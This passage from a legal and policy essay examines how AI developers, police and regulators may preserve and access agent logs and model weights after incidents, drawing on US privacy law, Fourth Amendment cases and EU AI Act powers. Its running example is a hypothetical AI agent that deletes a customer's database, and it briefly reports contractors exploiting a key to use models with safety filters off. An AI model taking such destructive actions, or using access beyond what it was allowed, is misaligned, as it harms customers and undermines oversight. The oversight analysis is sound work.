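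The objection is more serious when one record leads to another that will disappear sooner. Suppose the agent sent data to an outside company's tool server, which deletes its records after an hour, and only the agent's log shows which company. A hold on the log won't help, because the company's records will be gone by the time the engineer has permission to read it. She also can't ask the company to hold its records, because she can't identify the company without reading the log.

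The test works here if she applies it to the record that is about to disappear. She has less than an hour to save the outside records, approval will come too late, and she can't place a hold without the server's address. These facts support a quick look at the list of addresses the agent contacted, but not reading the customer's conversation. A company that expects this problem could approve such searches in advance, or have software contact every outside service when an incident begins.

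### When stopping the harm destroys evidence

Responders are under pressure to contain AI agents quickly. In *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, Eddy (2026) reports that CISA published defensive guidance in December as government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure faced more AI-driven attacks. The faster responders contain an agent, the more likely they are to wipe a machine's memory or cut off a session before anyone has copied the data.

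Staff can reduce the loss of evidence by choosing how to stop the agent. Cancelling its passwords and access keys removes its power over the customer's account but leaves its own machine running. Disconnecting the machine from the network isolates it, much as the Faraday bag in *Riley* isolates a phone. On many cloud systems, staff can also suspend a virtual machine, which stops the agent and saves the machine's memory to disk. None of this requires pausing the underlying model, which may be serving thousands of other customers on different machines.

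If none of those methods works, staff should shut the agent down and accept the loss of evidence. Suppose an agent is deleting 200 customer orders a minute and copying its memory takes five minutes. It would delete another 1,000 orders during the copy, and few customers would accept that in exchange for a better explanation afterwards.

### Whether a hold is itself a seizure

Civil libertarians object that a hold can violate people's rights even if nobody reads the records. The ACLU argues in *The Government Cannot Force E-mail Companies to Copy and Save Your Account* that the government seizes an account when it makes a provider copy it, and so needs a constitutional justification. The group accepts that an emergency can justify this if officials have probable cause and good reason to think the evidence would be gone before they could get a warrant. But section 2703(f) requires neither.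 According to the ACLU, investigators regularly have tens or hundreds of thousands of accounts copied in case they become useful, and often take much longer than 90 days to return with a warrant.

*McArthur* gives this argument some support. The Court treated keeping Charles out of his trailer as a seizure, and approved it because the police had probable cause and took only two hours. Ninety days is more than a thousand times as long. But Charles couldn't enter his home unaccompanied, while a user whose account is copied can keep using it. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), a federal appeals court held that preservation requests to two internet companies were not seizures, because the user kept access to his accounts and the government got no data without further legal process.

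The court was probably right that copying interferes less with property than locking a door does. But it gave little weight to the user's power to delete, which is the reason police make these requests. Someone who deletes a chat about an illness expects it to be gone within 30 days, and a hold prevents that even if she never learns of it. This harms her, though normally much less than having a stranger read the chat would.

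The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict an engineer who places a hold for her own employer. The hold may still break the company's promise to delete customers' data on schedule, so the company's terms should say that it can keep records longer after an incident. The two conditions that the ACLU would impose on the police also make sense as a company rule. Before placing a hold, the engineer should have a specific reason to think that the records are connected with the incident and that they will otherwise be deleted.

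### Holding everyone's records

The order against OpenAI shows how much data a legal hold can cover. The news organisations suspected that some users were getting their articles through ChatGPT but couldn't identify those users, so the company had to keep the deleted chats of a huge number of people who had nothing to do with the case. Even if no lawyer ever opened those chats, hackers could steal them and others could subpoena them. OpenAI said it stored them separately and gave access only to a small legal and security team, which reduces these risks but doesn't eliminate them as deletion would have.

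An incident involving one agent rarely needs anything so broad. In the database case, a hold on one session and the related account records would expose only one customer's data, and that customer probably wants an explanation anyway. If the engineer's tools only let her switch off deletion for everyone, she should copy the relevant files and switch deletion back on, ideally within the hour.

Holds also tend to outlast their purpose, because the person who placed one has little reason to remember it. Section 2703(f), which sets a 90-day limit with a single renewal, is a partial model. A company could use a much shorter period, perhaps a week, and delete the sealed copy automatically unless an approver extends the hold. The period has to be long enough for the approver to decide on the request before the copy is deleted. Otherwise, the engineer could use the deadline as a new excuse to open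 the copy early.

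## Who approves access inside a developer, and what happens in an emergency

The engineer needs approval from a manager at her own company. No US statute appears to require an AI developer to get outside permission before its staff read its logs or open its weights, and the security policies that Anthropic and OpenAI publish rely on internal approval. If she acted without approval, she would therefore be breaking a rule that her employer wrote and could change. In *McNeely*, by contrast, the police needed approval from a judge and had no power to waive that requirement.

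### What the law lets a developer read

The US statute most likely to restrict the engineer is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which makes it an offence to access stored messages without authorisation. Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that prompts and responses are "contents" of electronic communications under the act, and that AI companies are among the service providers it regulates. But section 2701(c)(1) exempts access that the provider authorises. In *Fraser v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance* (2003), a federal appeals court held that this exception covered an insurer's search of its own server for the emails of an agent it suspected of disloyalty.

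The exception protects the company more clearly than it protects the engineer. If company rules forbid opening customer logs without a manager's approval and an engineer does so anyway, a customer could argue that the company never authorised her access. The company could answer that she had a working password and was doing her job. The statute doesn't settle whether breaking an internal rule ends the authorisation, so a company that wants its staff to have emergency access should say so in writing beforehand.

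The exception also covers only reading. A separate section limits when providers can pass the contents of messages to outsiders, so an engineer who sends the log to a consultant needs another justification, such as the customer's consent.

Privacy terms also limit access. By default, Anthropic's employees may not read conversations on its consumer plans. The exceptions are chats that a user agrees to share as feedback and reviews by designated staff to enforce the usage policy. If an honest user's agent deletes the wrong files, neither exception applies unless the user reports it. Yet an archived version of the privacy policy allows Anthropic to use people's data for debugging and resolving security issues. This policy can be consistent with the access restriction, since a company may have a lawful purpose for using data and still restrict which employees can read it. For business customers,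 OpenAI limits access to stored API data to authorised employees who need it and specialised contractors, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms.

Microsoft did briefly promise to consult an outsider before searching customers' accounts. In 2012, it read a blogger's Hotmail account to find out which employee had leaked its software. When this became public in 2014, the company pointed out that courts don't issue orders allowing people to search themselves. It said that in future it would submit its evidence to a former federal judge and search only if the judge thought the evidence would justify a court order. Eight days later, after more criticism, Microsoft said it would stop reading customers' content in such cases and refer the cases to the police. The episode shows that a company can arrange independent approval when no court offers it. But it concerned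 a suspected theft from Microsoft, and referring a case to the police is a poor substitute when nobody suspects a crime and a customer only wants to know why an agent deleted its orders.

The published rules are stricter for weights. In a May 2025 report on its security measures, Anthropic said that any employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval and detailed logging among the protections for unreleased weights. It also describes an internal plan for investigating safety incidents, which does not include an outside approver.

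### What the approval protects

Since opening a log involves no needle, the comparison with *McNeely* depends on whether the approval step protects anything of similar weight.

Requiring prior approval for access to logs protects the people whose words are in them. Someone may have told a chatbot about an illness, a divorce or a plan to leave a job, and a business may have pasted in its source code or prices. In *Riley*, the Supreme Court protected this kind of privacy even though searching a phone involves no bodily intrusion. Access by a person threatens that privacy even if the developer's software already scans every conversation for signs of misuse, because a person could recognise a neighbour and gossip about her or sell her story.

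The privacy at stake varies by incident. In the database case, the customer lost its orders and would probably agree to let the engineer look at the log. Someone there may also be awake, since its shop has stopped working. Calling the customer could be the fastest way to get approval, and the customer's approval would be better than the manager's because most of the secrets in the log are the customer's. Customer approval would be less adequate if the agent had been handling a hospital's records, since the hospital can waive its own confidentiality but not necessarily its patients'.

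Approval for access to weights protects against theft and tampering. Anthropic explains that requiring a second person makes it less likely that one compromised account will expose the weights. An emergency exception weakens this protection, because a thief who has stolen an engineer's password can also invent an incident. If any upcoming deletion were enough to justify access without approval, the thief could schedule one.

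In the same report, Anthropic treated "sophisticated insiders" as outside the scope of these protections. Its policy at the time used that term for people who already had access to systems that process weights or could request it for a limited time. Those are the people who would use an emergency procedure. Two-person approval makes it harder for one of them to misuse the procedure, but Anthropic did not claim that its measures would stop a determined insider.

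Approval also protects the evidence. An engineer who opens the original log alone may change it accidentally, and she can't easily prove afterwards that she didn't do so deliberately, especially if she wrote the code that let the agent reach the live database. Having a second person agree beforehand what she will open, and recording what she does, protects both her and the inquiry. These safeguards do much less to make the inquiry independent if both people work for the manager who launched the product. A colleague from the same team doesn't meet Justice Jackson's standard of a "neutral and detached" magistrate.

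These interests are strong enough to support part of *McNeely*'s reasoning. Police needed a warrant in that case because the search meant drawing blood with a needle. But the rule that an officer who has time to get approval must get it doesn't depend on needles, and it applies wherever approval is worth having. Approval is usually worth having for weights and full conversations. It may not be for a bare list of the times at which an agent issued delete commands. A company could reasonably let on-call staff read such a list at any hour without approval, and it would then need no emergency exception for that list.

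### An ordinary request

Cloud companies publish more detail than AI developers do about how their own staff may look at customers' data. At Microsoft, a support engineer first tries to solve a problem with standard tools and data that the service generates. If that fails, the engineer requests higher permissions. According to Microsoft's description of the process, an automated service then checks how much the request covers, how the engineer proved their identity and the level of permission involved, and it may also require an internal approver.

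Microsoft customers who turn on Customer Lockbox make the final decision when an engineer requests access to their content. If the customer refuses or doesn't answer in time, the engineer gets no access (Microsoft, *Identity and access management overview*). If the customer agrees, the system logs the access and revokes it automatically when the allotted time ends. The feature covers Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, according to a note from a firm of independent analysts (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). With Google Cloud's similar product, Access Approval, staff need the customer's explicit permission, which the customer can withdraw at any time.

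These products are the industry's closest equivalent to outside approval. They are provided by contract, and only to customers who choose them. A request that goes unanswered is also refused, which is acceptable for a support ticket that can wait a few days but would mean losing evidence that is about to disappear.

Anthropic gives some business customers a record of when its staff view their conversations, but customers can't block the access. Under *Access Transparency*, staff may view covered conversations only for a published reason, such as investigating an incident that affects the customer. Within two business days, the customer receives an entry showing the time, message, team and reason, but not the employee's name. Anthropic also adds the entry to a signed log that the customer can check for tampering. Customers must request the feature and qualify for it, and it doesn't cover consumer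 accounts or conversations on Amazon's and Google's platforms.

Anthropic records preserving a conversation separately from viewing it, which fits the distinction between a hold and an examination. But its published reasons for keeping a conversation beyond the normal period are an investigation into a policy violation and a child-safety report. After an accident such as the deleted database, staff would have a listed reason to read the conversation but no obvious one to save it. Anthropic also says that preservation ordinarily follows human review. An investigator worried about losing evidence would want accidents to be a listed reason for preservation, and would want the conversation preserved before anyone reviews it.

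In the database case, an engineer making an ordinary request might ask to see the agent's session between 8:30 and 9:15 p.m., starting with its tool calls, to find out which instruction led to the deletion. An approver outside her team would check that the incident is real and that she is asking for no more than she needs to answer that question. The system would then give her a password that works on that session for an hour, record what she opens, notify the customer and end her access. If the tool calls didn't explain the deletion and she also needed the customer's messages, she would make another request.

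### An emergency request

The cloud companies make exceptions for emergencies. Emergencies that fall outside Microsoft's standard procedures and need urgent action don't trigger a Lockbox request. Google Cloud's *Introducing Access Approval and new Access Transparency services* exempts access that the law requires or that is "necessary to resolve a current outage or security incident".

Google's wording would help an engineer who has to open a live session to stop an agent. It would help less once the agent is off and the outage is over, because the engineer would then need access only to find out why the agent deleted the database, not to restore service. Microsoft's wording is looser, and someone could argue that a midnight deletion calls for urgent action. Neither company names the loss of evidence as a sufficient reason. Both exceptions concern the customer's approval, so Microsoft or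 Google may still require a colleague's approval.

A developer's emergency procedure could keep every part of the ordinary one that adds little delay. The engineer would still state her reason and the records she wants, which takes a minute or two. She would confirm that she has tried to place a hold and couldn't, as the three-times test requires. The system would give her access to one session for perhaps 30 minutes, record her screen, and immediately alert the security team, the sleeping manager and the customer. If another engineer is on duty, that engineer would watch. The only change would be that the approval decision comes at a fixed time after the access instead of before it.

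An alert gives somebody the chance to stop improper access while it is happening. Expiry matters because people find and use access that nobody has closed. In 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and used the models for work outside their assignments. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks, although Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. A key that expired after half an hour would have been much less useful to the contractors.

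Weights need a stricter rule, and a developer should let no one access them alone, even to preserve evidence. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems where its weights are stored so that it can catch a thief before the copy is complete. An investigator rushing to copy weights to another machine would look like that thief. If somebody has to save the current version of a model that keeps learning, the on-call engineer can have the system copy it inside the secure environment, without being able to open or export the copy.

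### Laws that let officials act first

Legislators have long faced the same design problem with surveillance, and three laws let officials start before a judge has approved.

| Law | Who decides first | Deadline for the judge's involvement | If the judge refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wiretap law, section 2518(7) of the federal criminal code | An officer specially designated by a senior Justice Department official or a chief state or local prosecutor | Officials must apply within 48 hours of starting to listen | The law treats the recordings as illegally obtained, and the people named in the application receive notice |
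| US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) | The Attorney General, who must tell a judge at the time | Officials must apply as soon as practicable and within seven days | Prosecutors can't use the material as evidence, and officials can use what it reveals about Americans only in narrow cases |
| UK Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | A government minister | A judicial commissioner must decide by the end of the third working day after the warrant is issued | The warrant ends, and the commissioner may order officials to destroy the material |

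If officials started at 11 p.m. on a Friday, those deadlines would fall on Sunday night, the following Friday and, if there were no public holiday, Wednesday. The American deadlines are for the government to apply, while the British one is for the commissioner to decide. A company should copy the British deadline because it puts pressure on the approver. An engineer can meet a deadline for applying by sending an email that nobody reads for a month.

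Each of these laws takes the judge out of the first step but leaves the decision with a senior or specially chosen official, so the investigator on the case can't approve her own request. An engineer who opens the logs on her own authority would have more freedom than an FBI agent starting an emergency wiretap. A company that uses these statutes as a model should at least require a second employee to agree, even if that person isn't the usual approver.

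The wiretap law requires an order in advance for most calls, even though a call's words are lost unless someone records them as the callers speak. Police can't order a conversation preserved while they seek approval. Under the categorical argument, every call between suspects would therefore be an emergency. Congress instead limits emergencies to immediate danger of death or serious injury, conspiracies that threaten national security, and conspiracies characteristic of organised crime. Even then, officers must lack the time to get an order and must have grounds on which a judge could issue one.

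FISA and the British law are more permissive. Under FISA, the Attorney General may authorize emergency surveillance when the government needs it before it could get an order with due diligence. British guidance on urgent warrants accepts a short-lived chance to gather intelligence as grounds, as well as a threat to life. These laws therefore support the weaker claim that losing information is sometimes a good enough reason to act first. But they concern spying on people who would hide or stop talking if they knew, and a developer's own agent can't escape with the log. The developer also controls when the log is deleted, while a wiretapper has no such control over a suspect's conversation.

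### What unjustified access should cost

Courts discourage illegal searches mainly by excluding the evidence from criminal trials, as they did with McNeely's blood test. The threat of exclusion does little to deter an engineer who wants to fix a product and doesn't expect to end up in court.

Copying the exclusion rule literally would be dangerous. Suppose she opens the log without a good reason and discovers that the model mistakes live databases for test copies. The company can't responsibly ignore this and let the agent delete another customer's orders. Under FISA, the Attorney General may let officials use information from a rejected emergency operation if it indicates a threat of death or serious harm. A company could similarly let staff use what they learned to prevent further damage, but forbid them to use it to blame the customer, reject its claim for compensation or discipline a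 colleague. The company would reseal the rest.

This works only if somebody enforces it, and the company has an obvious reason not to when the log helps its case. Staff also can't entirely forget what they have read. A contract could help by giving the customer, who would want the rule enforced, the right to object when the company relies on improperly opened records.

Discipline is simpler and sometimes suitable. In 2010, Google dismissed an engineer for breaking its privacy rules after reports that he had looked through teenagers' accounts. Dismissal makes sense for snooping, but not for a tired engineer who mistakenly thought a log was about to disappear. Engineers who expect to be dismissed for such a mistake will either freeze in a real emergency or avoid reporting what they did. A better first penalty is to suspend the engineer's emergency access until she has retrained. The developer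 should punish concealing an access or inventing an emergency far more severely than misjudging one.

The reviewer should judge a person's decision to open a log without approval by what she knew at the time, as courts do with police. The log's contents don't show whether she was right to open it. The reviewer should ask whom she called, how long she thought she had, why she couldn't place a hold and whether she stopped once her question was answered.

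The company should bear some of the penalty. If an engineer used emergency access because the only approver had switched off her phone, disciplining the engineer doesn't fix the cause. The review should result in someone fixing the rota, and a second emergency with the same cause should go to senior management. Telling the customer each time is probably the strongest sanction, because a customer who receives three notices of emergency access in a month may ask what is wrong or take its business elsewhere.

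### The case for immediate access

Incident responders have good reasons to dislike waiting for approval. The approver may be asleep, on a plane or dealing with the same outage. The messaging system staff use to request approval may have failed too. An approver who does answer may be a lawyer who can't tell why a record from the scaffolding matters, and who therefore either refuses something essential or approves everything. Meanwhile, the engineer requesting access understands the system and will be blamed if the evidence disappears.

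Availability is the easiest of these problems to solve. OpenAI says it has people ready to respond to security incidents around the clock, and a company that can keep an engineer on call can keep an approver on call too. If each approver fails to answer within 15 minutes one time in ten, calling three at once cuts the failure rate to one in a thousand, provided their failures are unrelated. The failures won't be completely unrelated, because a broken paging system would keep the request from reaching any of them, so the company also needs a tested list of ordinary phone numbers.

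The company can agree in advance what staff may access in the most common incidents. For example, when a customer reports that an agent has destroyed data, the engineer on duty might be allowed to read that session's tool calls and error messages for the previous 24 hours, but not the conversation. Justice Kennedy similarly suggested that states could write guidelines for blood tests. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to define their responses to particular scenarios beforehand and to run drills. Holding a drill at nine in the evening would show whether the approvers answer outside working hours.

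Advance rules also reduce how much an approver needs to know. A lawyer can check whether there is a real incident, whether a hold has failed and whether the request goes beyond the agreed list, but needs an engineer from another team to judge whether a narrower query would answer the question. Investigations may also be delayed by something other than approval. In one 2026 incident, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, already had its own logs but had difficulty getting a model to analyse them.

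The agreed scopes will suit incidents that resemble past ones better than new kinds of incident. If an agent does something nobody anticipated, the important record may be outside every list, and the engineer will again have to wait for someone to evaluate the request. Lists broad enough to prevent this would permit almost everything, so the approval requirement would no longer protect anyone.

Emergency access also tends to become routine. Hospitals have used it for years because a doctor treating an unconscious patient can't wait for permission to read a medical record. Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied the access logs of a Norwegian hospital records system in 2006 and found that staff bypassed the normal access rules too often for this to count as an exception. Nobody could realistically have checked the logs for misuse, because they were so large and the reasons staff gave were so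 often standard phrases. A developer may avoid this problem, since AI engineers investigate incidents far less often than doctors open records. It should still track how often emergency access is used, because a reviewer who can properly question two uses a month couldn't do the same for two hundred.

Small companies have the hardest time arranging independent approval. Even among 11 leading AI developers, Sidhu and colleagues found that only about half had public safety policies describing a dedicated framework for responding to incidents, although the companies may do more in private. A start-up that builds an agent on someone else's model may have four engineers and no lawyer. It can't keep independent approvers on call, and an outside firm that is available at night may know nothing about its systems. The start-up can ask the customer for approval when the customer is the victim. But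 if it suspects that the customer told the agent to do the damage, asking would warn someone with a reason to interfere with the evidence. The engineer would then have to ask a colleague who works beside her under the same deadlines and may have made the same mistake.

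## When police or regulators want the records

Suppose the customer whose database disappeared suspects sabotage by a former employee and calls the police. At eleven that night, a detective phones the engineer and asks her to send him the agent's log before the midnight deletion. Her manager's approval would no longer be enough for her to send it. The Stored Communications Act lets a provider look at messages on its own servers but restricts what it may give the government, and the Fourth Amendment limits what the detective may demand.

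### Prompts as the contents of a message

The act protects the "contents" of electronic communications. Pfefferkorn argues that this includes chatbot prompts and responses, although someone typing to a chatbot is not obviously communicating with anybody, and compares them to ordinary web browsing. A browser exchanges information with a server, with no person at the other end, and courts have treated those exchanges as electronic communications for more than 20 years. Courts have disagreed more about which parts are contents, but search terms and text typed into a website's form, which both closely resemble prompts, have qualified.

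The argument is strong for the customer's instructions and the agent's replies, but weaker for a delete command that the agent sent to a database, because no person wrote that command or expected to read it.

Section 2702 of the federal criminal code forbids providers to give the contents of communications to the government unless an exception applies. Section 2703 lets investigators compel disclosure. According to the Congressional Research Service, they need anything from a subpoena to a warrant, depending on the information. Section 2703's text lets them get some contents without a warrant, but a federal appeals court rejected that part in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), holding that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails that a commercial provider stores for them. In *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), Suarez and Mieczkowski treat *Warshak* as the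 main authority for protecting chat logs.

*Warshak* binds federal courts in only four states, but technology companies now commonly insist on a warrant for contents nationwide. OpenAI's policy requires a warrant or its equivalent. xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas and court orders, yet the FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. In 2025, a Homeland Security agent in Maine also used a warrant for a user's ChatGPT history, and he cited the Stored Communications Act in his application. Pfefferkorn takes the citation as a sign that the government thinks the act covers AI companies, though she concedes that the agent may have copied standard wording from an earlier case.

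### An exception for danger

Providers can disclose the contents of messages without a warrant in one kind of emergency. Under section 2702(b)(8), as published by FindLaw, a provider may give them to a government body if the provider believes in good faith that somebody is in "danger of death or serious physical injury" and that officials need the messages at once. The provider decides whether to disclose, and officials can't use this provision to force it to.

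Congress loosened the exception in 2002. According to notes in the U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010), an earlier version required the provider to "reasonably" believe that the danger was "immediate". Congress dropped both words but did not add the loss of evidence as a ground for disclosure.

The engineer therefore can't send the detective the log just because it will be deleted at midnight. The detective can make a preservation request, which the company must obey, and then apply for a warrant. He might still argue that the deadline is an exigent circumstance under *McNeely*, but that argument is weak when he can have the log preserved. Even if a judge accepted it, the statute's separate limits would still apply, because the exception is only to the Fourth Amendment.

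Other exceptions in the U.S. Code (2010) may help him. A provider may disclose contents when it needs to protect its own rights or property. It may also give police contents that it obtained inadvertently and that appear to relate to a crime. An engineer who came across a planted instruction while restoring the database could rely on this exception, but she could hardly call the discovery inadvertent if she had searched for it at the detective's request. The customer's consent is the simplest basis for disclosure, since the customer called the police and presumably wants them to read the log.

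### Three days of location records

A federal case from New Mexico shows how the danger exception works. On the evening of 8 September 2019, a woman told police that her five-year-old daughter had been missing for at least nine hours. Malcolm Torres, who had been looking after her, claimed she had walked out the front door that morning. A friend who visited at about eleven had found Torres very drunk, and he had said the girl was gone and talked about "the river". Police arrested Torres that night on unrelated warrants. They searched the area with dogs and volunteers but didn't find the girl.

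The next day, an FBI agent sent emergency requests to Google and Verizon for about three days of Torres's past location records. Google's form required him to describe the danger and explain why normal legal process would be too slow. Verizon took the explanation by phone and had him tick "yes" on a much shorter form. Both companies sent location data the same day.

Torres later asked the trial court to exclude the records. The judge refused in a 2023 opinion, *United States v. Torres* (FindLaw). He assumed, without deciding, that the requests were searches. Under the test he applied, the FBI needed an objectively reasonable basis to believe that someone's life or safety required immediate protection, and the manner and scope of the search had to be reasonable.

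Torres argued that there was no emergency because he was already in custody and couldn't hurt anyone. The judge answered that the girl was still missing and the FBI didn't know whether she was alive. The same argument could come up after a developer switches off an agent that has altered a hospital's medication records. A patient might still be about to receive the wrong dose, so the developer could tell officials that night which records the agent had changed.

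Torres also objected to the breadth of the requests, which covered several phone numbers and two email accounts. He compared them to searching a whole house for anything. The judge agreed that they were broad but found them proportionate, because the FBI had limited them to the period from about when other people last saw the girl to the day of the request. In the hospital example, that reasoning would support disclosing the agent's changes to the records, but not months of conversations with staff.

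The court's evidence about timing combines the time judges take to approve a warrant with the time companies take to respond. The agent testified that getting location data with a warrant typically took at least a few days, and sometimes two to four weeks. A judge might have signed a warrant within the hour, and Google and Verizon could have handled it as quickly as they handled the emergency forms. With a child missing, nobody should have relied on that. But if only evidence had been at stake, the companies' slow handling of warrants would have been a poor reason to skip the warrant.

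### What the Court decided in Chatrie

The judge in New Mexico avoided deciding whether the requests were searches because the law was unsettled. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain seven days of a phone's location records from a wireless carrier, but it did not decide whether the same was true for shorter periods. The Court resolved that question in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026.

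In 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police had no suspect, so they got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to produce records of phones that were near a place at a particular time. Google first gave them anonymous data for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during a one-hour period. The police picked nine and received two hours of their movements. They then picked three, and Google supplied their names, including Okello Chatrie's.

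The justices held by six votes to three that the police had conducted a search. Justice Kagan, writing for five of them, considered the third-party doctrine, under which people lose their expectation of privacy in what they voluntarily give a company. She thought location records were far more revealing than the bank records and dialled phone numbers in the cases that established the doctrine. Google logged a phone's position about 720 times a day to within 20 metres, whereas the records in *Carpenter* gave it 101 times a day and to within a much larger area. She also thought users had not really shared the records, because they did not want anyone else to see or use them.

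The government replied that two hours of movements revealed little and that Chatrie had chosen to switch the feature on. Kagan answered that a single trip can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer, and that nearly everything people do on a smartphone requires them to switch something on.

The Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant made the search reasonable at each stage. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, thought the last two stages clearly failed, because police could choose which users to examine more closely without returning to a magistrate. The police had first wanted more data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Her reasoning would favour separate approval before an investigator moves from an agent's tool calls to a customer's messages.

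Kagan added in a footnote that police can still obtain location records without a warrant in exigent circumstances. If they claim the emergency is that the records will disappear, they have to satisfy *McNeely*.

In his dissent, Justice Alito treated Google's records like a bank's. Chatrie had given the company his location in return for a service, and Google had told users that it might share such information with police. Alito also thought two hours of movements around a public place revealed much less than the records in *Carpenter*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but agreed with Alito that Chatrie had disclosed his public movements voluntarily.

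Alito also complained that the ruling would change nothing for Chatrie, since courts can admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a defective warrant. Google moved the records onto users' devices in 2025, so it can no longer answer these warrants. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) agrees that Chatrie will probably gain nothing, but notes that many other apps still collect people's locations.

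### From locations to conversations

Parts of the reasoning in *Chatrie* apply well to chat logs, though the opinion doesn't mention AI. Kagan compared location history to a personal journal, and to the emails, documents and photographs that people regard as their own even when Google stores them. A chatbot conversation is more like a journal than a list of coordinates is. Suarez and Mieczkowski observe that people reason aloud in prompts and reveal motives they would never type into a search box.

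*Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) identifies a two-part test in the opinion, based on how sensitive the data is and whether the user shared it because they wanted the company to control and use it. Most chatbot users would have a good case on both parts, although they do want the company's model to process their prompts. Justice Gorsuch, who supplied the sixth vote, would ask instead whether the records are the user's property. Chatrie could edit, export and delete his location history, and chatbot users can usually delete their conversations.

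The main argument against protection is that the Court ruled only on phone locations. It left its decision on bank records standing, and Alito complained that nobody could now tell whether police need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases or Google searches. State courts already disagree about search records. According to the lawyer William Fallon, Pennsylvania's supreme court held in 2025 that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records. Colorado's supreme court found a privacy interest in search history in 2023, but under the state's constitution.

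A defendant named Heppner used Claude to prepare reports on his defence strategy and wanted to keep them from prosecutors. In February 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan rejected his claim of legal privilege. According to Jones Day's *Federal Court Rules That a Defendant's Communications With Generative AI* (2026), this was partly because AI users lack "substantial privacy interests" in conversations with a publicly accessible platform. Prosecutors will no doubt quote that phrase, but the privilege he claimed protects a client's confidential dealings with a lawyer and is separate from the Fourth Amendment. Police normally need a warrant to take a diary from somebody's desk, for example, even though a diary isn't privileged.

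Both arguments apply less clearly to agents. A panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* warned that people who use layered agents or outside plug-ins might have no reasonable expectation of privacy, because so many companies may have access to the data. The agent in the database case worked in a customer's cloud account and may have used several outside tools. Its log is also less like a personal journal, because it mostly covers a shop's orders. A court that follows *Warshak* and *Chatrie* should protect an ordinary person's conversations with a chatbot, but it could rule either way on an agent's commercial records.

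For now, the dispute may make little difference when police want one known suspect's chats, because they already tend to get warrants. In June 2026, another Manhattan judge refused to cancel a warrant to OpenAI for the ChatGPT records of a man charged with securities fraud, but left him free to claim privilege over particular items later. The dispute matters more for a reverse search, in which police ask a company to identify everyone who did a certain thing. If a series of databases were deleted, for example, police might ask a developer to identify every customer whose agent had sent a similar command. Most of those customers would have done nothing wrong, and *Chatrie* leaves open whether any warrant can authorise such a search.

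### Weights and the developer's own tests

A user's privacy is not the main concern when police want a model's weights, because the developer made the weights and they are not a customer's communications. The same is true of logs from internal tests in which staff gave the model invented tasks. The developer can hand over either voluntarily, and a user normally has no grounds to object, because people can't assert someone else's Fourth Amendment rights. But if staff tested the model on real customers' conversations, the logs contain those customers' messages, and the Stored Communications Act may restrict disclosure.

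If the developer refuses to hand over the records, police need a warrant or another legal order, since companies have Fourth Amendment rights in their own papers. Police can usually wait for the weights of a model that is still on sale. Test logs are more vulnerable, because a developer that concealed a failed safety test has a motive to delete the results, much as Charles McArthur had a motive to destroy the marijuana under his couch. Police with probable cause could secure the server, as they secured his trailer, and read the logs once they had a warrant.

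### Subpoenas and inspections

Regulators often begin with a subpoena, an order to produce documents or testify, such as the one California served on OpenAI. They can usually issue one without first persuading a judge that they have probable cause. The company gets a deadline, often days or weeks away, and can ask a judge to narrow or cancel the order before it produces anything. This allows an independent review before anyone in government reads the records, but only if the company objects, and its customers may not know about the subpoena.

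In *Chatrie*, Alito argued that for the country's first century, orders to produce documents were not searches. Kagan replied that *Carpenter* had already held that they can be. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) concludes that subpoenas can't compel phone-location records, and that court orders short of a warrant may no longer be enough for other equally sensitive information. A subpoena should still work for a developer's internal test logs, which reveal nothing about customers' private lives.

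A safety regulator may prefer to inspect the system in person. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court required housing inspectors to get a warrant if the occupant refused entry, but let judges issue one under general inspection standards, without evidence of a violation in that home. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court allowed inspections without a warrant in closely regulated industries if the law sets limits that adequately replace the warrant. AI development probably isn't one of these industries, because as of *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Court had recognised only four: selling liquor, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car junkyard.

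*Patel* also dealt with the danger of losing evidence. Los Angeles had made it a crime for hotel owners to refuse to show police their guest registers on demand. The Court held that owners must first have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand. An officer who reasonably suspected that an owner would tamper with the register could guard it until the hearing. An AI regulator could ask for similar authority to have logs sealed while a developer challenges its demand.

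### The EU AI Office

The EU relies on written requests to developers. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can require a model's developer to provide technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance.

If that information is insufficient, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk across the EU, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. The article doesn't mention weights, and it covers only the model, so the Office would need other powers to examine an agent that a different company had built on it.

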